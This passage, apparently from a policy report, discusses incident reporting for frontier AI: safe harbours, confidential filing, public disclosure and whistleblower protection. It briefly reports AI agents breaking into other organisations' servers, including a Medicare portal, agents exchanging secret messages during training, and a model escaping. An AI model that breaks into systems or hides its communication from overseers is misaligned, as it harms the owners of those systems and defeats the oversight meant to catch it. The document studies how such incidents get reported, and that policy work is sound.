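One argument for penalties is that most railway companies stayed out of a voluntary reporting system. CSET notes that the US government has moved from voluntary standards towards mandatory reporting in parts of cybersecurity. Immunity can also harm victims. If a company could gain immunity by telling a regulator that its AI agents had broken into someone's servers, the owner might have to pay for the repairs. Frontier developers are rich and have large legal departments, so they need less reassurance than a pilot who may lose a licence.

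The case for immunity is that an authority cannot punish incidents it never hears about. Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that expected a fine for each incident it found would have good reason not to start a search like Anthropic's in July 2026, which uncovered three break-ins. The case is stronger for near misses, since no victim needs compensation. Wei and Heim find a consensus among safety researchers that people should not face punishment for reporting their own near misses.

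India's 2025 AI governance guidelines keep penalties out of the planned incident database and leave punishment to existing laws. The guidelines are voluntary, and there is no evidence yet that Indian companies report more because of them.

Others would build protection into a mandatory regime. GovAI recommends pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, alongside a wider duty to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they report in good faith. Staying silent would then cost a developer money without anyone having to prove a violation first, though somebody would still have to judge good faith.

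A safe harbour can protect the report or the conduct it describes. The 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure protects only the report. Courts cannot admit the company's report as evidence, but a victim can still sue and prove the facts from other records. Protecting only the report is the better model for AI, because protecting the conduct as well would remove much of the incentive to test safely and is hard to justify once an agent has harmed someone outside the company.

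The protection should also depend on the report being prompt and complete. Cruise would have lost it on the first day. A developer would keep it if it reported a break-in within 72 hours and corrected its account as it learned more. Regulators could reduce fines for such a company, waive them entirely for harmless near misses, and reserve the largest for companies that knew of an incident and hid it.

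No single state can offer much certainty. A promise from California would not have stopped Alabama's subpoena or the European Commission's questions. A federal law could bind the states, but not the Commission. A pilot limited to one authority would therefore probably attract mostly the reports that worry companies least, so a disappointing result would not prove that safe harbours fail.

### Confidential filing and public disclosure

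Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for companies without excusing them for the incident. California and New York already keep incident reports largely out of public view. Confidential reports let companies describe a security flaw without revealing it to attackers, and an early explanation that turns out to be wrong is not made public.

Announcing a data breach lowers a company's share price only briefly, according to research that Kesari cites. Executives may therefore fear disclosure more than they need to. The finding also weakens the argument, made by supporters of publication, that bad publicity pushes companies to improve. Publicity is a weak substitute for a regulator, though it may have more effect on AI developers, whose customers include governments and hospitals that can choose a rival.

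Publication also lets outsiders check what a company tells them. Until the state sued, only OpenAI and the Attorney General's office could compare 27 incidents with more than 80. A regulator could allow that comparison by publishing how many reports it has received from each developer, without their contents. It should also publish how many test runs each developer reviewed, because otherwise the company that searches hardest for incidents will look the most dangerous.

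Incidents should never be kept confidential from their victims. Services Australia needed to know that an agent had entered its Medicare portal, whether or not the public did. The authority should require the developer to tell any affected organisation as soon as the developer can identify it, and publish a fuller account once the danger has passed.

### Employees who report

Employees often know about an incident before their company has decided what to do. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew about the dragging while officials did not. At OpenAI, staff noticed unusual communication between agents and let the training continue. In either case, an employee's report to an authority could have changed what happened next.

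Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified and punished is a main reason individuals stay silent, and that this fear persists even when a system is anonymous. When a government requires companies to pass on named reports, staff can also become less willing to use the company's internal channel. A law that requires developers to report more incidents could therefore reduce the number they hear about, unless it lets them remove employees' names first.

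SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and may also exclude an engineer on a training team who happens to see agents exchanging secret messages.

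California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. This is of limited help because most of the agent incidents of 2026 did not clearly break any reporting rule. Similarly, the EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, so an employee who reports an escape by an unreleased model may not be protected, because the Act may not apply.

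The protection should cover anyone who works on a model, including contractors, and reports of any serious loss of control, whether or not it breaks a law. As in aviation, staff could report to an agency that has no power to fine the company, without needing their employer's consent. The agency could remove names and look for patterns across developers, as NASA does across airlines. Employees on a small team, such as five people on a training run, could still be identified without their names, so they also need a quick way to challenge a dismissal.
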